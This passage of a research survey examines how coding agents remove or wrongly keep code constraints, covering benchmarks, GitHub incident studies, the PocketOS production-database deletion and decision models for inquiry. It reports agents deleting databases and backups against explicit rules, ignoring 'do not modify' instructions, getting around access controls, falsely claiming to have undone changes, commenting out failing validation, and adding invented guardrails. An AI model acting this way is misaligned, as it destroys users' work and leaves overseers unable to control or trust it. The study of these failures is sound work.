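The five correct pull requests needed no changes. Without a report of findings, Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable edited it in 20 and removed the feature in the other five. The agents seem to have taken an instruction to fix any problems as a sign that there were some. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, no agent changed anything. But in those runs the agents had a narrower instruction, to fix the reported findings, so it isn't clear how much the reports helped.

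Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, found a similar "action bias" on 200 tasks that needed no code changes, for example because the bug in an old report was already gone. Telling agents to reproduce the bug before changing anything helped, but it also led them to do nothing about partly fixed bugs that still needed work.

An agent may also bundle unneeded changes with a useful one. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an exceptional case in which an agent was asked to remove three lines of dead code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. To find out how common unrequested refactoring is, the researchers examined 3,691 sets of changes that agents had produced for 128 issues in Java projects. None of the issues was mainly about refactoring. About 21% of the agents' changes included some refactoring, compared with 37%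 of the changes that human developers had written for the same issues.

Tian and colleagues found that the odds of the code compiling were 58% lower when an agent had refactored, after adjusting for factors such as the difficulty of the issue and the size of the change. Refactoring had no clear link with whether the change resolved the issue. Refactoring that altered whole methods was associated with failure on both measures, while refactoring that removed something, such as a parameter, was associated with success on both. This is one of the few results here in favour of deletion, but it rests on only 114 sets of changes, and a model that correctly sees that a parameter is unnecessary may just understand the code better. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates are probably out of date.

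Tian and colleagues then had another model judge whether each refactoring was necessary and safe, and undo or repair those that weren't. Among changes that had failed to resolve their issue, the share that compiled rose from 19% to 38%, but only about 3% passed all the tests.

### Giving in to a false accusation

In the tests so far, agents mostly had to work out for themselves what the code was for. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents protect something when the reason for it is on record. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks. In some, the agent takes over correct work, and in the others it first does the work correctly itself. The agent then receives a false claim, from a person or another source, that this work caused a problem.

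In one task, a firewall rule blocks a range of internet addresses that attackers had used to test stolen passwords. The commit and an incident record document the decision. A colleague then claims that the addresses belong to a business partner and that the rule is holding up a deal. The agent can't reach the systems that would show whether the colleague is right, so it should keep the rule and ask for evidence. Other tasks involve suspected malware in quarantine or a folder of secret files that only its owner can open, and most of these safeguards would look like obstacles to someone in a hurry.

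After the agent finished, Mao and colleagues ran a fixed series of ordinary events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and measured damage by counting how many failed. Among 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol did damage in 48.2% of its runs. In one of them, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement certificate and recognized that removing the setting would cut off secure connections to the site, but it still removed the setting.

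Knowing a safeguard's purpose often didn't protect it, which is a problem for the view that an agent should find the purpose first. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make the damaging change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often cited the evidence against the change beforehand, as Claude Opus 5 had in about three fifths of its damaging runs. An agent's explanation of what a constraint does therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave it in place.

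Agents were especially likely to accept the accusation when it was part of the project's own notes or instructions, and they made the damaging change in 39.7% of those runs. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that an outdated instruction file could lead Codex CLI to rewrite working code.

Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that required agents to have new evidence, checkable in the files in front of them, before undoing or deleting verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 together, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. A program that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed a second time, lowered it to 11.9%.

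These are large improvements, but the test favours this kind of rule. Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, and the agent can never get the facts that would settle it, so an agent that follows the rule always keeps the work, and keeping it is always correct. If some accusations had been true, the same rule might have stopped agents from undoing real mistakes, but nobody has measured this effect.

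### Mistakes in both directions

An agent that never changed anything would do no damage in CAVE-Bench but resolve no tasks in RepoClean. An agent can therefore score well on one benchmark by being generally cautious, or generally willing to delete, without being able to tell needed code from obsolete code. RepoClean comes closest to testing that ability because it penalizes both leftover code and regressions, and the best model resolved less than a quarter of its tasks.

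The same model can delete too little in one test and too much in another. On the deletion-heavy issues that Ebrahimi and colleagues selected, GPT-5.6 Sol kept old code that the developers had removed in 6 of the 21 fixes that passed the original tests. In CAVE-Bench, it deleted a setting despite having information that a website needed it. Much of the difference seems to come from what the agent is asked to do. Agents asked for a repair left old code in place, agents asked to review correct code changed it, and agents given a complaint often removed whatever the complaint was about. Making a model more cautious about all deletions would therefore reduce harmful ones but probably leave more old code in place.

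None of these tests can show how often agents harm real projects, because the researchers chose how much of the test code would be obsolete, and no benchmark measures that proportion in real programs.

The regression counts are minimums too, because tests like the shop's would still pass after an agent deleted a needed safeguard.

The agents also worked without anyone to correct them. In a real project, an agent unsure about an old method could ask a developer. A reviewer would probably notice that a pull request had lost its main feature, but might easily miss a needed method among 257 deleted lines in 16 files.

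## What deployed coding agents have removed in practice

Users complain that coding agents delete safeguards and ignore instructions, but in code merged into real projects, agents delete tests less often than people do.

### Failures that users reported

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports that users file on a project's page) about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure during ordinary use. That left 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of these.

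Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 of the failures as high severity, meaning they took a lot of manual work to repair, and 150 as critical, meaning they caused immediate and irreversible harm. A failure could belong to several categories. In 221 cases an agent broke an explicit instruction, in 134 it destroyed data, code or system files without permission, in 100 it got around access controls, and in 86 it claimed without evidence to have done something. Only 13 were "evasive repairs", in which an agent hides an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause.

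Most of these failures probably don't involve unexplained constraints. An agent that breaks an explicit instruction has usually read it, so the failure is more disobedience than ignorance. But a few of the incidents resemble the shop's problem.

In one evasive repair, a user asked an agent to fix mismatched data types. The agent commented out the failing validation code so that it no longer ran, and left notes to come back to it later. Al Hasan and Biswas rate this as medium severity. Their scale is based on damage and repair effort, so a missing check can get a modest score even if it later lets in bad data that does serious harm.

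Another user was building a filter to block abusive usernames at registration, and the code contained a list of offensive words. The agent mistook the list for offensive content and deleted it, even though the user had selected "No" when asked to approve the change. This is the clearest case of an agent removing a safeguard because it misunderstood what the safeguard was for, though obeying the user's refusal would have prevented the deletion.

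A third user told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have undone the change. It had also added a library without checking that it worked on the user's platform, and this crashed the live system and forced an emergency rollback.

In one near miss, an agent relied on a CLAUDE.md file that was eight days out of date. It concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. Xu and Wu's experiments with outdated instruction files produced similar mistakes.

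Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 141 of the failures partly to agents treating critical files, such as login code, like any other file. Users' reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did, so the causes are less certain than the damage.

### The PocketOS database

The best-documented incident of 2026 happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds.

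According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found, which PocketOS hadn't realized allowed such deletions. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the agent had assumed the wrong environment and guessed instead of checking.

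*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the agent was also forbidden to take destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it "should have asked you first". The Verge warns that some details of the incident come from the agent's own account. A model's explanation of its own mistake can be plausible but invented afterwards, so the deletion is much better established than the reasoning behind it.

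PocketOS was down for about 30 hours, and its customers temporarily lost access to their records and bookings. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had yet made a similar statement. In six years, someone who doesn't know about PocketOS may think that delay is pointless, like the shop's wait.

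Al Hasan and Biswas mention an incident at the software company Replit, whose agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such behaviour by its own agents. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a repository. In another, an agent attempted migrations, which change how a database is organized, on a production database. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to the model being "overeager" and taking initiative the user had not intended.

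### Why issue trackers cannot give a rate

Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble while users were reporting these 547 failures. The 326 high or critical failures would be about one in 3,000 tasks if the agents had done a million, and about one in 300,000 if they had done 100 million.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Many users never file a report, and companies often deal with failures privately. People are most likely to report a failure that they noticed and that harmed them, so severe cases make up a larger share of the reports than of all failures. Al Hasan and Biswas also filtered reports strictly, which may have excluded poorly documented incidents.

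For the same reason, comparisons within the reports can mislead. Bug fixing and setup work account for over 65% of the failures, but they may also account for much of what people ask agents to do. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded roughly twice as many failures in July 2025 as in June, which could mean that agents got worse or that more people were using them.

### Tests deleted in merged work

A comparison with human work avoids some of these problems. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests merged by 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. In 18,375 of them, an agent had left a trace, such as a branch name or a co-author listing. The study treated the other 95,759 as human work, although some agents may have left no trace.

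They compared pull requests within each project, because projects differ both in how they treat tests and in how much they use agents. Suppose people delete tests in 20% of their pull requests in one project and 4% in another, while agents do so in 10% and 2%. If 90% of the agents' pull requests are in the first project and 90% of the human ones are in the second, the combined rates are 9.2% for agents and 5.6% for people. Agents would seem to delete tests more often, even though they do so less often in both projects.

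In the real data, combining the projects hid a difference between agents and people. Overall, both changed test code in about 60% of pull requests, but within a typical project, agents did so in 55% and people in 46%, after adjusting for the size of the change.

The table shows how often a pull request deleted at least one test, again in a typical project and for changes of the same size. An odds ratio below 1 means pull requests made with agents had lower odds of deleting a test.

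| Tests deleted | Human | With an agent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pull requests that changed only tests | 8.1% | 4.6% | 0.51 |
| Linked to other code that the pull request changed | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Not linked to the other code changed | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.61 |

Pull requests made with agents were also less likely to modify existing tests and more likely to add new ones. The gap in deletions was smallest for tests linked to the code being changed, which a programmer may have to delete because the function they check is gone. So agents may be deleting tests mainly when they have to. This can let obsolete tests pile up, which fits the complaint that agents preserve too much.

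The difference may partly reflect the tasks people give agents. Developers who ask agents for new features and do the cleanup themselves would produce the same pattern. The averages also don't hold in every project. Milanese and colleagues estimate that agents delete tests more often than people in 8% to 30% of projects, depending on the kind of deletion.

An agent can weaken a test without deleting it, by removing or changing its assertions. In a typical project, about 14% of the tests that either group modified had at least one assertion removed or rewritten. The odds ratio was 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.85 to 1.20. The measure can't distinguish changes that weaken an assertion from changes that improve it.

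Modified tests rarely lost every check of their own. This happened to 0.79% of the tests modified with agents and 0.49% of those modified by people. These cases were concentrated in a few projects. Agents were clearly more likely than people to leave a test without checks in seven projects, and clearly less likely in none. Some of these tests may be fine, because a programmer can move the checks into a separate function that the test calls.

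### What merging hides

Studying only merged pull requests can make agents look more careful than they are. Suppose agents delete a needed test in 10 of every 100 pull requests, and reviewers reject 8 of those 10 along with 42 others. Of the 50 that are merged, 2 (4%) delete a needed test, compared with 10% of all the pull requests agents submitted.

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects rejected 46% of the agent-written fixes it examined. Among pull requests meant to improve performance, Qi and colleagues found that projects merged 41% of those written by agents and 80% of those written by people.

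That gap exaggerates how much worse the agents' work was, because people often merge their own pull requests. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones. Many rejections also have nothing to do with bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found a visible failure by the agent, such as failing tests, in only 126. Others were duplicates, had gone inactive or had no clear reason for rejection.

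Users also correct agents before the code reaches review. In the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. If an agent deletes a safeguard and the user has the agent restore it, the merged code won't show the mistake.

However, review may not have caught much in the projects Milanese and colleagues studied. Most were small, with a median of three people submitting pull requests, and half the pull requests made with agents were merged within about 36 minutes. Agents' preference for new tests also doesn't seem to depend on review. Dipongkor and colleagues sampled 4,882 pull requests from agents, including unmerged ones, and found that 1,983 added tests while 1,500 modified existing ones.

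### How both pictures can be right

Agents can be fairly conservative on average and still cause hundreds of serious incidents, because they make so many changes. If one change in 10,000 removed a safeguard that somebody needed, the dataset of 2.7 million changes that Qi and colleagues drew on would contain 270 such removals. Issue trackers would contain many alarming reports even though nearly every user had a good experience.

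The two methods also cover different kinds of action. Someone can normally object to a pull request before it is merged, and git can restore any code it deletes. An agent that runs commands on a live system may have neither protection. The PocketOS agent deleted the database through a direct request to Railway, so no one reviewed the deletion first, and it would not appear in a study of merged code. Setup and configuration work often gives agents access to live systems, and 68% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed in such work were high or critical in severity. The low rate of test deletions in merged code is therefore weak evidence about what agents will do with access to a production system.

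Neither method would likely detect the removal of the shop's two-second wait. The wait isn't a test, so Milanese and colleagues would not have counted it. Customers who paid twice would complain to the shop, which might never connect the charges with a change an agent made weeks earlier. The closest evidence is still the unmentioned changes in behaviour that Qi and colleagues found in merged speed-ups.

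## Whether an agent can recover the reason for a constraint

An agent can learn the reason for a constraint before removing it only if someone wrote the reason down or still remembers it. RepoClean can't measure how often this is true, because its researchers erased each project's version history. Other researchers have studied where programmers keep their reasons and what happens when a model searches for them.

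### Where people keep reasons

Programmers often struggle to learn why code is the way it is. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, surveyed developers at Microsoft about 19 possible problems. The most common was understanding the reason behind a piece of code, which 66% called a serious problem. When asked about the details, 73% said it took a lot of effort to find out whether code was only a temporary workaround.

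These developers read the code first and then asked a colleague. They mostly avoided design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. A developer who learned a reason from a colleague rarely wrote it down, partly because adding a comment meant going through the process for changing code. Some also weren't sure enough of the reason, or didn't want to become the expert on it. So the next person with the same question had to interrupt the same colleague.

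Developers now discuss more of their reasons in writing, on sites such as GitHub. Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant (2022), in *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, found that most developers can usually find the reason for a commit, and that 55% normally need less than ten minutes. In hard cases, 46% spend more than half an hour. They give up when the documentation is poor, the change is too large to follow or the author has left. The side effects of a change, which someone removing a constraint most needs to know, are among the hardest things to find out.

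Written reasons are scattered across different records. In software, a comment may explain a line and a commit message may explain a change, but the original complaint is usually in an issue report and the discussion of how to fix it in a review. Outside software, the reason may be in a contract, as with the hospital's ceiling lifts, or in the preamble to a regulation. Some reasons are not written down at all, such as the second manager's reason for looking at invoices, which only the manager remembered.

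When an agent wrote the code, the prompt may also contain the reason for a constraint. *Tracybot* (2026) links each line an agent wrote to the prompt behind it, but leaves the developer to write down the reasons. The link won't help much if the prompt was "fix checkout".

### What the records of 63 commits contain

Stetsenko argued, without measurements, that version histories rarely explain why changes were made. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) provide measurements in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. They read, sentence by sentence, the comments, commit messages, issue reports, pull requests and reviews related to 63 commits from five open-source Java projects, looking for nine components of a rationale. The components came from a list that Al Safwan and colleagues had drawn up by asking developers what they wanted to know.

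| Component | Commits with it in any record | Commits with it in the commit message |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (what the change should achieve) | 61 | 60 |
| Need (why anyone wanted it) | 34 | 10 |
| Alternatives not chosen | 9 | 0 |
| Alternative chosen | 4 | 0 |
| Validation (evidence that it works) | 2 | 0 |
| Side effects | 2 | 0 |
| Maturity stage | 1 | 0 |
| Constraints (limits on how to make the change) | 0 | 0 |
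| Dependency | 0 | 0 |

Developers nearly always gave a change's immediate purpose in the commit message, such as adding a setting, but seldom explained why anyone needed it. Sun and colleagues found most of the needs in issue reports and pull requests, and for 29 of the 63 commits they found no stated need anywhere. Only 3 of 68 sets of code comments contained any part of the rationale. No single kind of record held all seven of the rationale components they found, though pull requests held six.

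Constraints missing from these records are a problem for anyone who wants to replace old code. In the shop, the programmer had to allow for a warehouse system that takes about a second to cancel an order. If programmers generally leave out such limits, an agent might learn from even a well-documented fix that the wait prevents double charges, but not how long the wait has to be.

Most programs, such as a shop's private payment program written in a hurry, are probably worse documented than these. The five projects are popular and hold their discussions in public. Sun and colleagues also left out very large changes and changes that mixed several purposes, to get commits that were more likely to have a clear rationale. But they didn't search chats or mailing lists, which may contain some of the missing reasons.

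How much an agent can learn from commit messages depends on the project's customs. Linux encourages its developers to explain their motives in them. In *CoMRAT*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) used an automatic classifier on five parts of Linux and found a reason in 85% to 99% of the messages. An agent that read only commit messages would probably learn a lot in Linux, but in the Java projects it would miss 24 of the 34 recorded needs. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Linux study used a looser definition of a reason.

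### A crash that the commit message left out

Sun and colleagues give an example from OkHttp, a library that Android apps use to fetch data over the web. One commit removed support for ALPN, which lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use. The commit message reads "Dropping ALPN support" and includes no reason.

A comment describing the changed code mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4. Two issue reports explain the bug. The Android function that sets up ALPN wasn't safe for several tasks to use at once, and apps that used it could crash. In one report, developers also discussed small workarounds that might do until enough phones had a corrected version of Android.

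Suppose an agent later notices that ALPN is missing and proposes putting it back. It would learn from the commit message only that somebody had removed ALPN on purpose. It would learn from the issue reports which crash to look for, and that the reason no longer applies once the app doesn't have to run on the faulty versions of Android. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) describes a searchable project history that stores each decision with the conditions behind it, so that an agent can check whether those conditions still hold.

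The same issue report could also mislead an agent. One commenter recommends a workaround, and someone replies that the app already contained it and still crashed. An agent that read only the first comment would think the developers had a solution they never tried.

### What Argus's two scores mean

Sun and colleagues built a tool, Argus, that does this searching automatically. It collects the records linked to a commit, has a language model label the sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative, and then writes a short summary of each. On 50 of the commits, it scored:

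recall = rationale sentences found / all rationale sentences in the records = 164/176 = 93.2%

precision = rationale sentences found / all sentences labelled as rationale = 164/319 = 51.4%

These totals include goals, which are easy to find and don't explain much. For needs alone, recall was 91.1% but precision was only 39.2%, because 79 of the 130 sentences Argus labelled as needs were wrongly labelled.

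If someone is deciding whether to remove a change and Argus finds no need for it, the linked records probably don't contain one, because Argus has high recall. The change may still have had a need that nobody recorded, as with nearly half of the 63 commits. If 54% of commits have a recorded need and Argus finds about 91% of those, it will find the real need for roughly half of all commits.

The low precision is a much bigger problem for an unsupervised agent than for a person. Argus labelled 130 sentences as needs across 50 commits, fewer than three per commit on average, so a programmer could quickly check them against the code. An agent that took them all as true would be wrong more often than right. For example, one commit only removed an unneeded package, but a linked issue contained a complaint that debug mode wasn't recording certain messages, and Argus labelled that complaint as the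 need for the change.

Argus's summaries have the same weakness. About half of the 50 commits had no recorded need, but Argus still wrote one for nine of those, more than a third. Twelve programmers tried the summaries and mostly liked them. Their most common request was a link from each summary to its sources. Sun and colleagues collected the programmers' opinions but did not test whether they understood the code any better.

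Two newer models did worse than o4-mini, the model Argus normally uses. With the same instructions, precision for needs fell to 29.7% with GPT-5.2 and 19.3% with Gemini 3 Flash. Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models read motives into sentences that only describe the code. Instructions tailored to each model closed part of the gap. All three models are now out of date, and current ones may well make fewer of these errors.

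Benchmarks that ask models questions about code give conflicting results on how hard "why" questions are. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) found questions about design reasons and trade-offs much harder than questions about where something is. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tested a different system, reported the highest scores on "why" and "how" questions. Both benchmarks presumably leave out reasons that nobody can recover, because each question needs a known answer to grade against.

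### Guards against failures that never happened

A model can also invent a reason when it has complete and accurate records. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a model reads logs of an agent's work and adds rules to prevent the failures it sees. The logs came from a simple board game. The model could switch on any of four additions to the agent. One of them blocked a "special-rule violation", which could not occur in the game unless the researchers inserted it.

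When Wang and colleagues did insert one, five models switched the guard on in all 60 runs. When the logs showed only ordinary legal moves, the models never did. Wang and colleagues then used logs in which every move was still marked as legal, but the same square happened to come up repeatedly in some games. In 15 of 60 runs, the model switched the guard on and said that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule. Some board games have a rule against repetition, but this one didn't. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 runs and two models for none, so the combined rate of 25% does not apply to models generally.

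The mistake needed three conditions: a pattern that looked like a familiar rule, an instruction that implied there were failures to fix, and no statement that the list of rules was complete. Removing any one of them reduced the number of mistakes to zero. An agent asked to explain the shop's wait faces much the same conditions. Payment programs contain waits for several familiar reasons, the question implies that this one has a reason, and nobody can assure the agent that it has seen everything relevant.

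The invented guard also tended to stay. In another experiment, the model worked in rounds and could add guards but not remove them. Even with a neutral instruction, 11 of 60 runs had the guard by the fourth round. It blocked nothing, so it never lowered the system's score.

In a real project, a guard added for an invented reason would come with a commit message that stated the reason confidently. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes how this could start. A model reviewing a code change warned of SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query, but the change made a program fetch a user's details in the background and contained no query. If a programmer had added a check in response, its commit message would have named a real kind of attack, and a later agent would have had little reason to doubt it. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* suggests training agents on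 misleading histories as well as useful ones, so that they learn when to rely on what they read.

### How a false reason does harm

An agent that infers a plausible but false reason for a constraint can keep it after it has become useless. Suppose the agent decides that the shop's wait gives the database time to copy each order to a backup. The shop will always need backups, so the agent keeps the wait even after the shop has replaced the warehouse system that needed it. Every customer then waits two seconds unnecessarily.

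A wrong explanation can also get a useful constraint removed. Suppose the agent decides instead that the wait keeps the shop within the card company's rate limit. It finds that the company has dropped the limit and deletes the wait, as Chesterton's rule seems to allow. Customers then pay twice. The agent would have done less harm with no explanation, because it would have had a reason to ask somebody. People's explanations need checking too, like the one Debian's maintainer received.

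### Testing a reason on the two-second wait

A correct reason for a constraint should predict what goes wrong without it, and roughly how often. Wang and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, in which the system accepted a new guard only if the model pointed to a game containing a failure and a program confirmed that the guard prevented it. With this rule, no run acquired the invented guard, and every run still got the guards it needed. They had a program that could recognize every violation in the game, which nobody has for a shop.

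The shop's agent can still compare what each explanation predicts.

| Proposed reason for the wait | What happens without it | What the second reading should show now |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse cancels duplicates late | Some customers pay twice | A few orders newly cancelled |
| The card company limits requests | The company rejects some charges at busy times | Nothing new |
| Customers edit orders at the last moment | Some customers pay for the old version | A few orders with different contents |

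The card company's limit doesn't explain why the program reads the order a second time. An explanation that doesn't account for all of the code is probably wrong or incomplete, so the agent should look for another.

The agent can test the late cancellations in a copy of the program. It changes the stand-in for the warehouse system to cancel a duplicate after one second instead of at once. The program then makes one charge with the two-second wait, but two with no wait or a half-second wait. So the wait would prevent double charges if the warehouse system were that slow. But the agent wrote the delay into the test, so the test can't show that the real system is slow.

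To test whether late cancellations still justify the wait, the shop has to keep the wait and log the live orders that change between the two readings. If the wait still catches about five duplicates a day, the chance of a day with none is less than 1%. If the log stays empty for several days, either the new warehouse system has made the wait unnecessary or late cancellations were never the reason for it.

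An empty log still wouldn't make it safe to delete the wait. It would count against both explanations that involve a change to the order, but it wouldn't show whether there is a limit on requests, which the agent would have to check with the card company. Evidence for one reason also doesn't rule out a second, as with the pause that had two uses.

An agent can't safely test some of the possible reasons for a constraint. To find out whether the second signature on invoices deters fraud, the firm would have to stop requiring it and wait to see whether fraud occurred. If a law or contract requires the signature, payments may still go through without it, so the agent has to check whether the requirement still applies.

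## Whether cheap inquiry weakens the case for leaving rules alone

An agent can read a program's version history in minutes, so looking for the reason behind a constraint takes much less time than it used to. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that people put off replacing old systems because understanding the code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI has reversed this. IBM reports that one client, a social insurance organization, cut the time needed to find superfluous COBOL code from about eight hours to about 30 minutes. Both companies sell AI tools for this work, and code that looks superfluous may still be needed.

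Making constraints easier to investigate seems to support two opposite conclusions. One is that people no longer have an excuse for keeping a constraint that nobody can explain, since they left such constraints alone because investigating them was hard. The other is that people no longer have that excuse for deleting a constraint without investigating it. Each conclusion is right about some constraints, and a simple model helps to show which.

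### When a removal pays

Let p be the chance that a constraint is needed, G the gain from removing a useless one, and L the loss from removing a needed one. Removing the constraint without any inquiry is then worth, on average:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Removing a constraint without investigating it has a positive expected value only if p, the probability that the constraint is needed, is below G/(G + L). Suppose that removing a useless constraint saves a day of work (G = 1), that removing a needed one loses 20 days (L = 20), and that p is 0.2. The expected value of removal is then 0.8 − 4, or −3.2 days, because p is above the threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Keeping the constraint has a value of 0, so a team with no time to investigate should keep it.

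Now suppose an inquiry costs c. If the constraint is needed, the inquiry finds the real reason with probability s. If the constraint is useless, the team accepts a false reason with probability f. The team removes the constraint only if it finds no reason:

value = (1 − p)(1 − f)G − p(1 − s)L − c

remaining chance of need = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Let c be 0.1 days (about 50 minutes) and f be 0.1. If s is 0.9, a policy of inquiring and removing the constraint if no reason turns up is worth 0.72 − 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.22 days. Finding no reason lowers the chance of need to 2.7%, which is below the threshold, so removal is worthwhile. If s is 0.6, the same policy is worth −0.98 days. Finding no reason then leaves a 10% chance of need, so the team should still keep the constraint. Even if the inquiry took no time, the policy would be worth −0.88 days.

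Accuracy therefore matters more than speed. To break even in this example, an inquiry must find 84.5% of real reasons if it takes 0.1 days, and 82% even if it takes no time. The tool Argus would find the real need for about half of all commits, well short of either threshold. Speed matters once the inquiry is accurate enough. If it finds 90% of real reasons, an eight-hour inquiry would lose 0.68 days, while a 30-minute one would gain 0.26.

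Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to withhold treatment, test first or treat at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The National Academies give the example of a patient whose chance of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors wouldn't order that test for diagnosis, because they would make the same decision after either result.

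The table gives the two corresponding thresholds for constraints, with G, L and f as before. Between them, the team should investigate first.

| Cost of inquiry | Real reasons found | Remove without inquiry if the chance of need is below | Keep without inquiry if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 90% | 3.3% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 days | 90% | 1.1% | 27.6% |
| Free | 90% | 0.6% | 31.0% |
| Half a day | 60% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
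| 0.1 days | 60% | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Free | 60% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Suppose an inquiry finds 90% of real reasons and the time it takes falls from half a day to 0.1 days. The team should start investigating some constraints it used to keep automatically, such as one with a 20% chance of being needed, and some it used to delete automatically, such as one with a 2% chance. But if the inquiry finds only 60% of real reasons, the team should keep the constraint with a 20% chance without investigating it, however quick the inquiry becomes.

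These results depend on L, the number of days the team loses to a bad removal. If the team can reverse a bad removal quickly enough to lose only 3 days, the threshold rises to 25%, and even removing the rule without inquiry gains 0.2 days on average. If the team loses 100 days, an inquiry that finds 90% of real reasons isn't good enough to justify removal.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced an economic argument for delaying irreversible decisions. Suppose a government can either develop a piece of land now, which it can't undo, or preserve the land and decide later. If it will learn more about the consequences in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra benefit, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

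Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives a formula for it. Applied to a constraint, with E standing for an average over the possibilities, it is:

value of waiting = E[max(remove, keep)] − max(E[remove], E[keep])

The first term is the average result if the team decides after learning the facts, and the second is the best it can expect if it decides now. Suppose a constraint has a 3% chance of being needed and the shop couldn't undo the harm from removing it. Removing it now is worth 0.97 − 0.6, or 0.37 days. If the shop will know for certain next month, it can wait and remove the constraint only if it turns out to be useless, which is worth 0.97 days on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 days, and the shop should wait unless delaying would lose more time than that. Irreversible actions can still be justified. *Quasi-Option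 Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual.

Fisher points out that waiting has this value only because people learn something in the meantime. A team that leaves a constraint alone for six years without investigating it gets none of that value. The argument supports keeping a constraint during an inquiry, and the inquiry may take only an afternoon if an agent can find what it needs in the records.

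The argument changes if people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, but they thought such cases were unusual in environmental decisions, because research can usually reveal the likely damage without development.

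The shop's two-second wait is one of the usual cases, because the shop can log late cancellations while keeping the wait. The second signature on invoices is an exception if its purpose is to deter fraud.

### Asking several agents

If inquiry takes almost no time, a team could try to make up for poor accuracy by asking several agents. Suppose three agents each find 60% of real reasons, and their mistakes are independent. All three would miss a real reason only 6.4% of the time. They would also accept more false reasons, but if asking them took no time, removing a constraint only when all three find no reason would be worth 0.33 days, compared with −0.88 days for one agent.

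However, the agents' mistakes may not be independent. If the reason for a constraint is in an old email that no agent can open, a tenth agent will miss it too. Suppose this is true of a fifth of all needed constraints. Of every 100 constraints, 20 are needed, and the agents would still remove 4 of those 20 no matter how many agents checked. Those 4 removals would lose the team 80 days. Removing all 80 useless constraints would gain 80 days, so the team could at best break even.

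The evidence on shared mistakes comes mostly from other tasks, such as writing code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program and their versions often failed on the same inputs. They tested 48 versions written by coding agents on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Having three versions vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

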